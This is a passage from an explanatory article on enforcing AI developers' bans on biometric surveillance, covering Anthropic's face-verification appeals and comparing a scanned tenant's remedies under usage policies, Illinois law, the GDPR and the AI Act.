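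Enforcement can still be worthwhile if the replacement is worse or takes time to set up. Klein said AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. If so, even a ban that only raises the cost of surveillance could reduce the number of people an agency can watch. Neither company has published evidence of the size of this effect.

### Face scans for the developer's own checks

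Anthropic also uses face scans in enforcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that some users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned can appeal by proving their identity. They submit an identity document and a selfie to Persona, which computes a face template and compares the two. An Anthropic spokesperson said this applied to a "small subset of users". The privacy policy that covers these checks took effect on 8 July 2026 and applies only to consumer accounts, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*.

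This is verification, and if the user agrees, it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's rule against collecting biometric data without permission. But someone who will otherwise lose an account has limited freedom to refuse. The check also creates a security risk. The Next Web reports that about 2,500 files connected with Persona were accessible on a US government-authorised server, though it is unclear how sensitive they were.

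### What the scanned person can do

Suppose a landlord in Chicago uses ChatGPT to write software that makes templates of his tenants' faces from lobby camera footage. A tenant who finds out can report him to OpenAI, which may close his account, but she can't force it to. OpenAI's terms are an agreement between the company and its user, the landlord. Some legal systems let outsiders enforce a contract that was meant to benefit them, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy gives the people scanned such a right. The landlord can appeal if OpenAI bans him, but the policy gives the tenant no way to appeal a decision not to ban him.

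OpenAI's terms send many disputes to arbitration, but a tenant who never accepted them for this use would have a good argument that her landlord cannot rely on them against her. The Lensa users did not have this argument because they had accepted that app's terms.

| Rule | Who can act | What can follow | Main limits for the scanned person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer | A warning, restrictions or loss of access | She is not a party to the contract, and a ban does not delete her template |
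| Illinois's biometric law | The scanned person | Damages and a court order | She has to sue, and government contractors are exempt |
| GDPR | A data protection authority, on a complaint or its own initiative; the scanned person can also sue | A fine, a deletion order or compensation | Authorities struggle to enforce decisions against companies with no local assets, as with Clearview |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A market surveillance authority, on a complaint or its own initiative | A fine | The fine does not go to her, and many harmful uses are outside the bans |

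The tenant's best option is to sue under Illinois law. She would not have to prove any harm beyond the missing notice and release, and she could ask the court to order the landlord to destroy her template. Damages depend partly on whether he was negligent or reckless. His breach of OpenAI's policy could help her argue that he was reckless, because he had accepted terms that required consent for a face database, but the breach does not itself violate the statute.

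If the same building were in Lyon, she could complain to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. She could also sue for compensation under the GDPR if the scan had caused her damage. The AI Act would probably not help. The landlord took the pictures himself, so the ban on untargeted scraping would not apply, and he is not working for the police.

All of these remedies depend on her finding out about the scan. The GDPR lets her ask the landlord whether he holds data about her and what it is. Illinois law requires him to tell her before he scans her face, but if he ignores the requirement, she may have no sign that he scanned it. The developer may know more than she does if it has investigated his account. Anthropic says it shares information about surveillance operations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, though in Mali the authorities were running the system.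 Anthropic does not mention notifying the people under surveillance.
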